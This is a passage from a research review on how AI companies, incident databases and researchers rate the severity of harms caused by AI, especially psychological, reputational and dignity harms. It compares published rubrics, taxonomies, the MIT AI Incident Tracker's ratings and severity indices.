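In September 2026 OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it will disclose misaligned behaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three disclosure tracks. OpenAI will disclose a case within six business days if the case is ready and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. The track depends on how much investigation remains, so staff do not have to agree on a severity level before the disclosure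 period starts. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

In 2025 Anthropic published a taxonomy of AI harms that covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to people's autonomy, meaning their ability to make their own choices. It lists factors to weigh, such as how many people a harm affects and how long it lasts, but does not assign severity levels. Two members of staff could therefore use it to describe the same incident and still disagree about whether it needs an immediate response.

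Like OpenAI's, the frontier safety frameworks that Meta and xAI published in 2025 focus on catastrophe. Neither was written to help staff rate incidents such as a sexualised picture of a private citizen. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI says it drew on that framework for its own criteria. xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control.

Meta had detailed internal rules about non-physical harm. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of the company's content standards for its chatbots, which sorted sample answers into acceptable and unacceptable. The standards listed some answers that demeaned people because of their race, and some romantic conversations with children, as acceptable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children.

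These standards told staff what a chatbot may write. They did not rate incidents, but they could still affect ratings. If a company has already approved a kind of answer, triage staff may reasonably conclude that the chatbot worked as intended and there is no incident to rate.

### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2021, Twitter ran what it billed as the industry's first bounty competition for algorithmic bias, described in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*. Entrants received the code of an image-cropping model and looked for ways it could do harm. Four judges scored the entries using a rubric that covered the type of harm, the damage it did and the number of users affected. The types included stereotyping and psychological harm.

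Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team in charge, said writing the rubric was the hardest part. Researchers had produced many taxonomies, but the team found very little that broke harms into separate items and assigned a value to each. In its announcement, Twitter said it wanted to set a precedent for the industry.

The contest is good evidence that a company can write a rubric for stereotyping and distress and get judges to use it. It is weaker evidence about triage, because the judges never had to compare a stereotype with an outage, and no engineer was waiting for their decision to know whether to put other work aside. All the entries also concerned one model, which Twitter had already moved away from using after finding racial and gender biases.

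The winner told The Next Web (2021) about another limit, which is that algorithmic harms often result from design rather than mistakes. If a company builds an algorithm to maximise engagement and it spreads clickbait, there may be no "bug" that the company wants to fix.

X, formerly Twitter, did not carry the idea into its regular bounty, which requires each report to demonstrate "security impact".

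### What each document grades

| Company | Document | What it grades | Non-physical harms covered | Levels for those harms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI severity classification, security part | A flaw | Exposure of private data | Yes, Low to Critical |
| Microsoft | AI severity classification, content part | Harmful output | Hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, unfairness and others | No, only in or out of scope |
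| Microsoft | Azure content filter | A piece of content | Self-harm and others | Yes, four |
| Microsoft | Harms modelling | A planned product | Emotional and psychological injury and others | Yes, as a design risk |
| Google | AI bug bounty | A reported attack | Leaks of sensitive data | Only reward amounts |
| Red Hat | AI security ratings | A flaw | Theft of users' data | Yes, but none for harmful content |
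| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | A model's capability | Economic damage | Only at catastrophic scale |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | A model's capability | Economic loss, harmful manipulation | None for manipulation |
| OpenAI | AI Safety Incident Response Plan | An incident | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anthropic | 2025 account of harms | Kinds of harm | Psychological, economic, societal, autonomy | No |
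| Meta | Chatbot content standards | Sample answers | Demeaning and sexual content, among others | No, only acceptable or unacceptable |
| Twitter | 2021 bias bounty | A demonstrated harm | Stereotyping, psychological harm and others | Scored by judges |

OpenAI's response plan is the only document in the table that grades incidents themselves, and OpenAI has not published the scale. The others grade things that come before an incident or make up part of one.

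### Is it reasonable to leave content unrated?

Microsoft's point about context is strongest for reports from researchers. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce a slur in a test has hurt nobody, and how bad the slur would be depends on who might see it. After a real incident, staff can find out the context, such as that the caretaker works in a school and that 40 people read the accusation. Microsoft also uses context in its security ratings. It moves the same prompt injection up or down a level depending on whether the victim has to click, and it considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. So context may justify leaving a laboratory demonstration unrated, but not a real victim's complaint.

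People also disagree far more about what counts as hate speech than about whether somebody copied a file. Sorting reports into in scope and out of scope gives staff one boundary to argue about, whereas four severity levels would give them three. That is an advantage, especially if the level would otherwise depend on who is on duty, but staff still have to decide what hate speech is. Microsoft sells a filter that grades harmful content at four levels, so it evidently considers such grading possible. It could fairly reply that rating an incident's effect on a person is harder than rating a sentence.

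Google's argument is about who should handle these reports. A security engineer has no special knowledge of eating disorders, and a bounty might bring in thousands of nearly identical screenshots. Sending the reports to another team makes sense if that team has its own way to rank them and can call on engineers when needed. Kenway, François and colleagues similarly argue in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* that companies need "digestive systems" to prioritise, assess and act on reports of algorithmic harm.

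Without such a system, a report with no severity level could easily be handled after every report that has one. In its rubric for online services, Microsoft promises to "always prioritize" fixing Important and Critical issues, but that promise doesn't cover an unrated content report. Staff may still fix the problem quickly, but Microsoft has not published a rule requiring them to.

Another reason, which these companies do not give, is that content problems can be hard to fix. Engineers can often patch a leak, and they use the severity level to decide how soon to do it. A model's habit of stereotyping may need retraining, and it is not obvious when that work is finished. But companies also use severity levels to decide who hears about an incident and whether anyone writes a postmortem, and neither decision depends on having a quick fix.

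### What companies have not published

Published rubrics are a skewed sample of the rubrics companies use. Security teams publish theirs partly so that researchers know which reports are worth sending, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy regulators. A company has less reason to publish a scale for distress or defamation, because victims will complain whether or not they have seen one. Microsoft and Google may therefore use unpublished scales for these harms. Meta's standards show that a company can have long, specific rules without the public knowing.

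The main unknown about OpenAI is its incident response plan, which the company says covers a range of safety incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether the plan mentions humiliation or mental illness, how high either can rank, or whether one victim is enough for a high severity level. They also cannot tell whether staff follow the plan.

The information Microsoft leaves out is mostly about results. It has not published how many content reports it finds in scope, how many lead to a change, or how long those changes take compared with fixes for security flaws rated Important. With those figures, outsiders could tell whether handling content reports "without severity ratings" amounts in practice to giving them a low rating.

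## How do incident databases put different harms on one scale?

Researchers who collect AI incidents publish the scales they use, so outsiders can check them in detail. They also deal with a wider range of harms than a security team does. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which includes fatal car crashes, wrongful arrests, fake pornography and discriminatory adverts. Anyone who rates all of these on one scale has to decide, for example, how a death compares with a week in jail.

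AI companies do not have to act on these ratings, but a company that wanted to add distress or discrimination to its own rubric would find few other published examples to copy.

### One level for the whole incident

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, created its first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2021 and used it on 100 incidents. Two annotators independently classified each incident and recorded, among other details, its overall severity level. In the definitions on the database's *CSETv0* page, each level from "moderate" upwards has one clause about harm to people's bodies and another about all other harm.

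| Level | Bodily harm | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None mentioned | Minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy |
| Minor | None mentioned | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths | A material effect on financial, property, social or political interests, or on civil liberties |
| Severe | Grave injury or death of a small number of people | Significant disruption of those interests or liberties, at least across a region or country |
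| Critical | Deaths of many people | Serious disruption of financial, property, social or political interests, nationally or globally |

A sprained wrist is enough for "moderate", and one death is enough for "severe", the second-highest level. If police jail a man for a week because a face recognition system confused him with someone else, his case is also "moderate", because the effect on his civil liberties is material. It can't be rated any higher, because for this kind of harm "severe" requires disruption across a region or a country. The clause on physical injury depends on how many people were hurt and how badly, while the clause that covers civil liberties depends on how far the disruption spreads.

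The list no longer includes civil liberties at the "critical" level. This may be an oversight, since an annotator could treat a mass loss of liberty as harm to political interests.

At "minor" and every level above it, harm that nearly happened counts the same as harm that did. If a driverless car stops just short of a pedestrian it would have killed, the incident is rated "severe", one level above the week in jail. Annotators recorded near misses in a separate field, so researchers can filter them out.

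Annotators could also record psychological harm as a type of harm, but none of the definitions of the five levels mentions it. Suppose a chatbot terrifies a girl and she stops sleeping. It's unclear from the definitions whether this counts as an injury. An annotator could decide that it does and rate it at least "moderate", or decide that nobody was injured and look for a level among the clauses on property, politics and liberties.

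Reputational harm has a similar problem. If the school caretaker whom a chatbot falsely called a convicted criminal loses his job, the harm is "moderate" because his financial interests have suffered. If he keeps his job but loses his friends, the annotator has to decide whether friendship is a "social" interest. That word appears beside "political" and probably refers to something larger. For group-targeted harm, annotators recorded whether race, sex or religion determined who suffered, but the definitions of the severity levels don't include this factor.

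### Tangible and intangible harm

CSET's second taxonomy has no severity levels. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework behind it, which divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and establish for certain afterwards whether it occurred. The paper's examples are a broken arm, a damaged car and lost income. Nobody can observe intangible harm directly, even if its causes and effects are visible. It includes psychological harm, pain and suffering, loss of trust, and damage to a company's reputation.

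Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the difference with a child who watches a violent video on YouTube. A bystander can see the video and the child's tears, but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child never cried. The harm would also be hard to verify months later, unlike a broken arm.

Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harm because people agree more about tangible harm, which makes the data more consistent and easier to share. Their annotators agreed most often about deaths and disagreed more about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club used an AI camera to follow the ball, but it kept following a referee's bald head. Some people might call that a disappointment for the fans, and others might say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. Hoffmann and Frase add that countries differ so much over what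 counts as harm from libel that claimants look for a country whose courts are likely to favor them.

CSET's explanation supports the idea that scales favour losses an outsider can confirm without asking the victim. But it concerns the evidence for a harm, not its severity. CSET's taxonomy classes scraped skin as tangible harm and a year of depression as intangible, though Hoffmann and Frase don't claim that the scrape is worse. Still, a database with better records of scrapes than of depression will make scrapes easier to study, and policymakers who rely on it may come to think of AI harm mainly as tangible harm.

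Intangible harm can also become tangible, for example when a distressed person pays for treatment. The distress then appears in the data as a financial loss, so the data captures less of the harm to victims who can't afford treatment. Some events cause both kinds of harm from the start. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a system that led it to wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Hoffmann and Frase count the families' debts as tangible harm and the system's unequal treatment of immigrants as intangible harm.

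For the AIID, CSET recorded only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they were fairly common in the database, interested policymakers, and were relatively easy to assess. They left privacy violations and psychological harm for possible later editions. Annotators therefore did not record psychological harm, which the earlier severity levels had also left out.

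Some cases are awkward to classify in the AIID version. Hoffmann and Frase describe deepfake pornography as an intangible harm to reputation and mental health, but the AIID version has no category for either, so an annotator would have to enter it as harmful content or as a violation of rights.

CSET made intangible harm easier to record in one respect. A tangible harm must fall on a specific person or thing that could in principle be identified, but for an intangible harm it is enough to describe the group affected. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of Google's advertising system, which showed adverts for criminal record checks more often on searches for names that suggested the person was Black. This harm can be recorded without finding a particular person who lost a job over it. The rule suits group-targeted harm well, since victims often don't know they were affected.

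The annotation form has a field for the "tangible harm level", which sounds like severity.

CSET's scale separates harm that happened from harm that nearly happened or could happen later. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Annotator 1* page shows that annotators choose between these stages using CSET's definitions. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread in future work, and said that research on how to measure them was ongoing, "in particular for intangible harm".

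### Sixty-nine harms without levels

Abercrombie and colleagues also left out severity, but they named far more non-physical harms. They define 69 specific harms, grouped into nine types. Eleven are psychological, including addiction, isolation, trauma, harassment and over-reliance on a system. Two are reputational, defamation and loss of trust, so the caretaker's case fits easily.

One study compared nine taxonomies, including its own and CSET's. All except CSET's covered psychological harm, while seven covered physical harm and only four covered reputational harm. Taxonomists therefore seem quite willing to recognise psychological harm, and the difficulty lies in grading its severity.

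Some harms are still hard to classify under these definitions. Abercrombie and colleagues define "dignity loss" as a perceived loss of value, or disrespect, that results in withdrawal, lost relationships and public stigma. A woman who never learns that her neighbour made a fake nude of her may suffer none of these. Her case fits better under "dehumanisation/objectification", which covers depicting people as objects, regardless of the consequences.

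Volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in early 2024 to test the wording. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly, and revised definitions that people had interpreted differently.

Abercrombie and colleagues warn that classifying an event can make it seem less important, because it invites comparison with other events. They are especially concerned about harms that devastate one person or a small group but are unknown to everyone else. This is a fair objection to any severity scale, but a triage team with more complaints than it can handle at once still has to compare them.

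If a company added severity levels to this list and summed them for each incident, it could count much the same wrong several times. For example, one fake nude could be scored five times, as objectification, harassment, loss of dignity, loss of privacy and loss of control over one's image.

### Ten scales side by side

Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took on the severity problem that CSET had postponed. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate every incident in the AIID. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms in ten categories based on CSET's. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm from that structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings.

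Mylius's scale originally ran from 0 to 10. The AI Incident Tracker's *June 2025 Update* (2025) cut it to five levels, with new definitions meant to be less ambiguous. The tool is now the MIT AI Incident Tracker, and the company Arcola AI runs the model behind it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest published version of the ten-category table, adapted for a survey of experts. Six of its columns appear below in shortened form. The other four cover infrastructure, property, the environment and democratic norms.

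| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Differential treatment | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or moderately offensive content such as slurs | None, or noticeable bias | None, or minor inconvenience | None, or a contained leak of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech, up to harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Clear to systemic discrimination | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
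| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment, up to incitement to violence affecting thousands | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Large coordinated attacks, up to mass radicalisation | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Systematic violations, up to near-total suppression, for hundreds of thousands or millions | Data of more than 1 million people, up to the collapse of privacy across a society |
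| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of society, or of shared truth | Systemic oppression worldwide | Abolition of rights, up to a catastrophe across continents | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

Level 3 includes a single death, a loss of $1 million, and harassment or incitement affecting thousands of people. (The scale's word is "casualties", which presumably means deaths, since level 2 already covers severe injuries.) "Affecting thousands" may apply only to incitement, in which case the harassment of one woman with fake nudes could reach level 3. Otherwise, harassment would have to affect thousands of people to rank with one death.

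The rights column is worse at ranking harm to a single person. Level 1 covers minor inconveniences, and level 2 starts with restrictions on thousands of people. Neither level describes the case of a man jailed for a week after a mistaken facial recognition match, because he suffered much more than an inconvenience but is only one person.

In other comparisons, non-physical harm ranks as high as serious physical harm, or higher. If an AI system in a hospital leaves a patient paralysed, the physical harm is level 2, the same as a leak of identifiable data about one person. A leak affecting 1.1 million people is level 4, above a train crash that kills 60. Few people would accept either ranking. The table therefore gives too much weight to privacy and little to wrongs against a single person's liberty, rather than always ranking physical harm first.

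This version has no column for distress or reputation. The caretaker's shame is therefore not rated separately, but if he loses $30,000 in wages, his case is rated 2 in the financial column.

### The three new columns

The current scale has thirteen categories, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. The newer ones are psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which broadly means damage to people's ability to know what is true. Every category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

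With a psychological column, distress no longer has to be classified as offensive content or a medical expense. How much this helps depends on the threshold for each level. The column corrects a real omission if one person's breakdown can reach level 3, but most individual cases will stay near the bottom of the scale if level 3 requires thousands of people to be harmed, as it does in the rights column. Reputational harm still has no category of its own.

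A rating of 1, "Negligible", also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. For psychological harm, a 1 can mean that the victim was slightly upset, that nobody was upset, or that the journalist didn't ask about it. The tracker's raters work from press and public reports, so many of these ratings probably reflect missing information. Physical harm ratings also combine negligible and unreported harm, but reporters usually mention deaths.

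### Why taking the highest level compares categories

Mylius does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". A 3 for privacy is worse than a 2 for privacy, but it is not necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical harm. On this view, the table contains ten separate ordinal scales that use the same numbers.

Comparing levels only within a column is careful, but it makes most incidents impossible to rank against each other. One incident then outranks another only if its level is at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. Suppose a trading program loses its owner $5 million, which is level 3 for financial loss and level 1 for everything else. The paralysed patient's case is level 2 for physical harm and, leaving aside medical costs, level 1 for everything else. Each incident is higher than the other in one column, so neither outranks the other.

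MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the expert survey, told participants to use the highest severity level wherever several types of harm were possible. Under that rule, the trading loss is a 3 and the paralysis is a 2, so the trading loss ranks as worse. The rule uses only the order of the levels, but that order has to hold across types of harm as well as within each one. Anyone who applies the rule has to accept that a level 3 financial loss is worse than a level 2 physical harm, a comparison Mylius declined to make.

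One preset search in the *Incident View* on the MIT AI Incident Tracker's website selects malicious incidents whose highest severity score is at least 4 and sorts them by that score. The incidents at the top of the list may have received their highest scores for quite different kinds of harm.

Saeri and colleagues show how much a harm's ranking depends on where each column's thresholds lie. In their draft, a financial loss became catastrophic at $10 billion. During pilot testing they found that some risks already caused more damage than that every year, so they raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the physical column unchanged. A $20 billion loss, which had ranked with a million deaths, now falls into a gap between levels because level 4 still stops at $10 billion.

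In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues object that the scale has no way to combine categories, and that its descriptions don't fit distress, dependence or violations of dignity.

### What 272 experts did with the table

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, such as fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy. Experts rated the severity only of the risks they knew about, and each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

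For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and once assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures. The experts were forecasting whole classes of risk across the world, whereas a triage team rates one event that has already happened, so the study tests the table under different conditions from those of triage.

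Without new countermeasures, the risks with the highest average severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, all at 3.49 out of 5. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The last two are largely non-physical, so such harms can rank near the top of the table when they affect whole societies.

Averages of severity levels can mislead because the levels are ordinal. An expert who puts all 100 points on level 3 gives the same average as one who puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5, though the second expects a 50% chance of catastrophe. The experts' probabilities of catastrophe avoid this problem and separate the top risks more clearly, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. They still depend on the columns being comparable, since a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a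 global loss of privacy.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. They also think experts may have focused on harms that are easy to quantify, such as financial loss. If so, taking the highest level would favor measurable harms even when the table has a column for other harms, because raters would more easily picture a large loss of money than a large loss of dignity.

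Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of AI risks using a table, and also asked all of them to pick the three risks that concerned them most without using it. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked twentieth for severity but eighth among the experts' concerns. The table had no column for psychological harm, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns it didn't fully capture. They also suggest that people may have picked well-known risks outside their own field, since everyone chose from all 24 risks when naming their concerns. The experts may also have thought overreliance very likely to cause harm but seldom severe harm, in which case both rankings could be right.

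## What do the ratings of recorded incidents show?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has severity ratings for every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID), so it is the best available record of how physical and non-physical harms score on a severity scale in practice. On average, its ratings are higher for malicious content and rights violations than for physical harm. These averages mostly reflect how often each harm occurs, rather than how high its severity rating is when it does occur.

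### How reliable the ratings are

The tracker's language model rates severity from a list of harms that it generated in an earlier step, so it cannot rate a harm missing from that list. The tracker also stores a short reason and a measure of confidence for every decision, so people can trace its mistakes.

In April 2025 Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off, sometimes because the original reports were thin or inconsistent. The scale then ran from 0 to 10, so a one-point gap meant less than it would on today's five-level scale. Errors were more common in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those with numerical thresholds. Ratings for discrimination are therefore probably less reliable than ratings for deaths or financial loss, but Mylius did not say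 whether they tended to be too high or too low.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's website now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study with a similar result. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of ten incidents and rated each incident for ten types of harm. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings, which the researchers compared with those of eight language models.

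The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It equals 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The two reviewers' severity ratings had a kappa of only 0.31, which by convention counts as "fair" agreement. Several models' ratings had an equal or higher kappa when compared with the consensus.

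Matching two people who often disagree is a low standard. The comparison also favours the models, because they were compared with the reviewers' consensus, from which discussion had presumably removed some mistakes, while each reviewer was compared with the other's uncorrected ratings. But kappa can be low even when raters usually pick the same level, if nearly all the ratings are 1, so the reviewers may have agreed more often than a kappa of 0.31 suggests.

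The pilot was too small to show whether people agree less about rights violations than about injuries, and it did not cover the tracker's new category for psychological harm. The team plans a larger study, but more reviewers may not remove all the disagreement, because some of it comes from the incident reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, found that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable and suggested ways to handle doubts about the extent and severity of harm.

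### A severity index

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents as of 10 June 2026. Each incident had ratings in ten categories, none of them for psychological or reputational harm. Each category had separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the available information.

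To summarise a category in one number, they used an index from *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025). The data have six possible levels, from 0 to 5. Suppose a category contains three incidents at level 1 and one at level 3. The calculation has four steps.

1. Give each level a height, in equal steps. Level 0 gets 1/6, level 1 gets 2/6, and so on up to level 5, which gets 1.
2. Line up the incidents from least to most severe along a horizontal axis of length 1, so that each takes up a quarter of it.
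3. Draw a line that rises, across each group of incidents, from the height of the level below to the height of the group's own level. Here it rises from 1/6 to 2/6 over the first three quarters of the axis, jumps to 3/6, and rises to 4/6 over the last quarter.
4. Find the area under the line. The first part is 0.75 wide and has an average height of 0.25, and the second is 0.25 wide and has an average height of about 0.58. The total is 0.33.

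If all four incidents were at level 1, the index would be 0.25. If all were at level 5, it would be 0.92.

Adding 0.5 to the average level and dividing by 6 gives the same answer. In the example, the average level is 1.5, and 2 divided by 6 is 0.33. The index is therefore a rescaled average of the levels. Like any other average of an ordinal scale, it has the weakness of treating the levels as equally spaced. It rises by the same amount when an incident moves from level 1 to level 2 as when one moves from 4 to 5, although Giudici and colleagues say it avoids imposing artificial distances between levels.

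For direct harm, malicious content has the highest index, at 0.359. Civil rights comes second at 0.316, and physical harm is seventh of the ten categories at 0.273. These indexes convert back to average levels of 1.65, 1.40 and 1.14. Physical harm also comes seventh for indirect and inferred harm.

### Why physical harm scores low

Most AI incidents injure nobody, and an incident without injuries normally gets a 1 for physical harm. These 1s lower the average, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean that the tracker rates physical harm leniently.

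Suppose there are 100 incidents. Five of them kill someone and get a 3 for physical harm, and the other 95 get a 1, so physical harm has an average level of 1.10 and an index of 0.27. Sixty of the same 100 incidents involve hate speech and get a 2 for malicious content, and the other 40 get a 1, so malicious content has an average level of 1.60 and an index of 0.35. Malicious content has the higher index even though every death is rated higher than every case of hate speech.

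Very different sets of ratings could produce the actual index for physical harm, which is about 0.273. Roughly 200 of the 1,498 incidents could be at level 2 and the rest at level 1, or roughly 100 could be at level 3 and the rest at level 1.

Working out how severely the tracker rates each kind of harm requires the spread of levels among only the incidents where that harm occurred. Giudici and colleagues do not give this for any category. They come closest for direct financial loss, with 1,166 incidents at level 1 and 10 at level 5, but the 1,166 include both incidents in which someone lost a few thousand dollars and incidents in which nobody lost anything.

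Users of the tracker's website can filter incidents by category and severity, so they could count the incidents at each level from 2 upwards. That would help, but it would miss harms rated as negligible. If the tracker gave almost every invasion of privacy a 1 and only the worst a 4, invasions of privacy would appear to be rated as severe, because the cases at level 1 would not be counted. A fair comparison needs separate codes for "no harm" and "negligible harm". The list of harms that the language model makes in its first step might be enough to produce them.

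The same problem affects trends over time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports that malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. This could mean that the content got worse, or only that more of the incidents involve such content. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, since systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the initiative's timeline.

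### Why another index reverses the order

Giudici and colleagues also calculated an inequality index, which ranks the categories in almost the opposite order. For each category, they counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then measured how unequal those counts were, much as economists measure income inequality with the Gini index.

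| Category | Severity index, direct harm | Average level, direct harm | Inequality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.370 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 1.37 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 1.33 | 0.387 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 1.14 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Property | 0.260 | 1.06 | 0.450 |
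| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 1.01 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The inequality index is high when most incidents share one level, whichever it is. A category would score 0.462 if all its ratings were 1 or if all were 5. Environmental damage has the highest index, 0.461, because almost all of its ratings are 1. According to the tracker's website, only one incident has been rated above 1 for direct environmental damage.

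Physical harm ranks fourth on this index for the same reason, so its position is not evidence that injuries are rated as especially severe in the tracker. Giudici and colleagues warn that high values do not by themselves indicate greater severity, but they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention when setting priorities. That advice is questionable if a category can rank high because it rarely occurs.

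### Three incidents compared

Giudici and colleagues publish some of the individual ratings for the first three incidents in the database, and these are more informative than either index. Incident 1, which concerns harmful content shown to children, scored 3 for malicious content. Incident 2, which injured warehouse workers, scored 2 for physical harm. Incident 3, which harmed airline passengers and crew, scored 4 for physical harm.

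Ranking these incidents by their highest level puts the content shown to children above the injuries to workers. This suggests that severity scales do not always place non-physical harm below bodily injury. The ranking is consistent with the tracker's published definitions, which cap injuries without a death at level 2.

However, three incidents printed to illustrate a dataset can't establish a general pattern, and Mylius does not treat a 3 in one category as worse than a 2 in another. The rating for incident 1 describes the content, not its effect on any particular child. It does not show how the tracker would rate a case in which one child had nightmares for a year or one man was falsely accused of a crime.

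### Severity by victim

Vei and colleagues first tried their index on a different dataset, 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. Non-physical harm appears to rank higher in those results. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical and psychological harm tied at 0.73, and reputational harm scored 0.67.

But these annotations had no severity levels, so Vei and colleagues instead ranked nine groups of victims, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. Any harm to the general public therefore counted as more severe than any harm to "vulnerable groups". They say this order was only an illustration and that users can choose their own.

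The index for each harm depends heavily on how the groups of victims are ordered. By rearranging the groups, Vei and colleagues could move the index for physical harm anywhere between 0.13 and 0.86, and the index for reputational harm between 0.23 and 0.76. The ranking of harms was stable when they swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups, but those are small changes. Physical and psychological harm tied because they affected similarly ranked groups of victims, so the tie doesn't mean they were equally bad.

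### Incidents involving children

Other researchers have counted incidents by kind of harm without rating their severity. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Most came from the OECD's incident monitor, which collects news articles automatically. The researchers gave each incident one code for harm to individuals and one for harm to the wider population.

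| Harm to individuals | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 |
| Psychological | 409 |
| Autonomy | 135 |
| Physical and health | 85 |
| Privacy, identity and information security | 75 |
| Five other categories | 39 |
| Reputational | 1 |
| Not enough information to code | 112 |

Harms to dignity and psychological harms make up nearly three-quarters of the incidents that received an individual code, and physical harms make up 7%. Sexualised depictions of children alone account for 316 incidents. A company that makes products for children and has no way to rate dignity and psychological harms could not rate most of the incidents the press reports.

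The exact numbers depend on the rule that each incident gets only one code. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nudes of their female classmates and shared them. Jiao and colleagues coded this as harm to dignity, so it does not count toward the psychological or reputational totals, even though it distressed the girls and damaged their standing at school. The rule probably explains why only one incident is coded as reputational.

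The boundary between physical and psychological harm also affects the count. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and Jiao and colleagues coded his death as a physical harm, as it would be under Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy. But Jiao and colleagues counted 69 incidents of self-harm, which usually injures the body, as psychological harm.

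Physical harm is also more prominent in the codes for the wider population, where 298 incidents concern public health or safety. The coders agreed reasonably well on categories of harm (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 on a sample of 150 incidents), but researchers conventionally want an alpha above 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

### Privacy incidents

Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, found 257 privacy incidents in 178 articles from 2024 in six American, British and Australian news outlets. They left out data breaches, the privacy incidents that security teams' scales handle best, and studied cases in which the technology worked as intended.

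In one case, a player of the game *Call of Duty* found a teenager's home address and posted it to other players. Some of them harassed him and repeatedly ordered food to his house, leaving him to pay for the food. A severity scale based on software flaws might have nothing to rate here, since the delivery service worked as designed.

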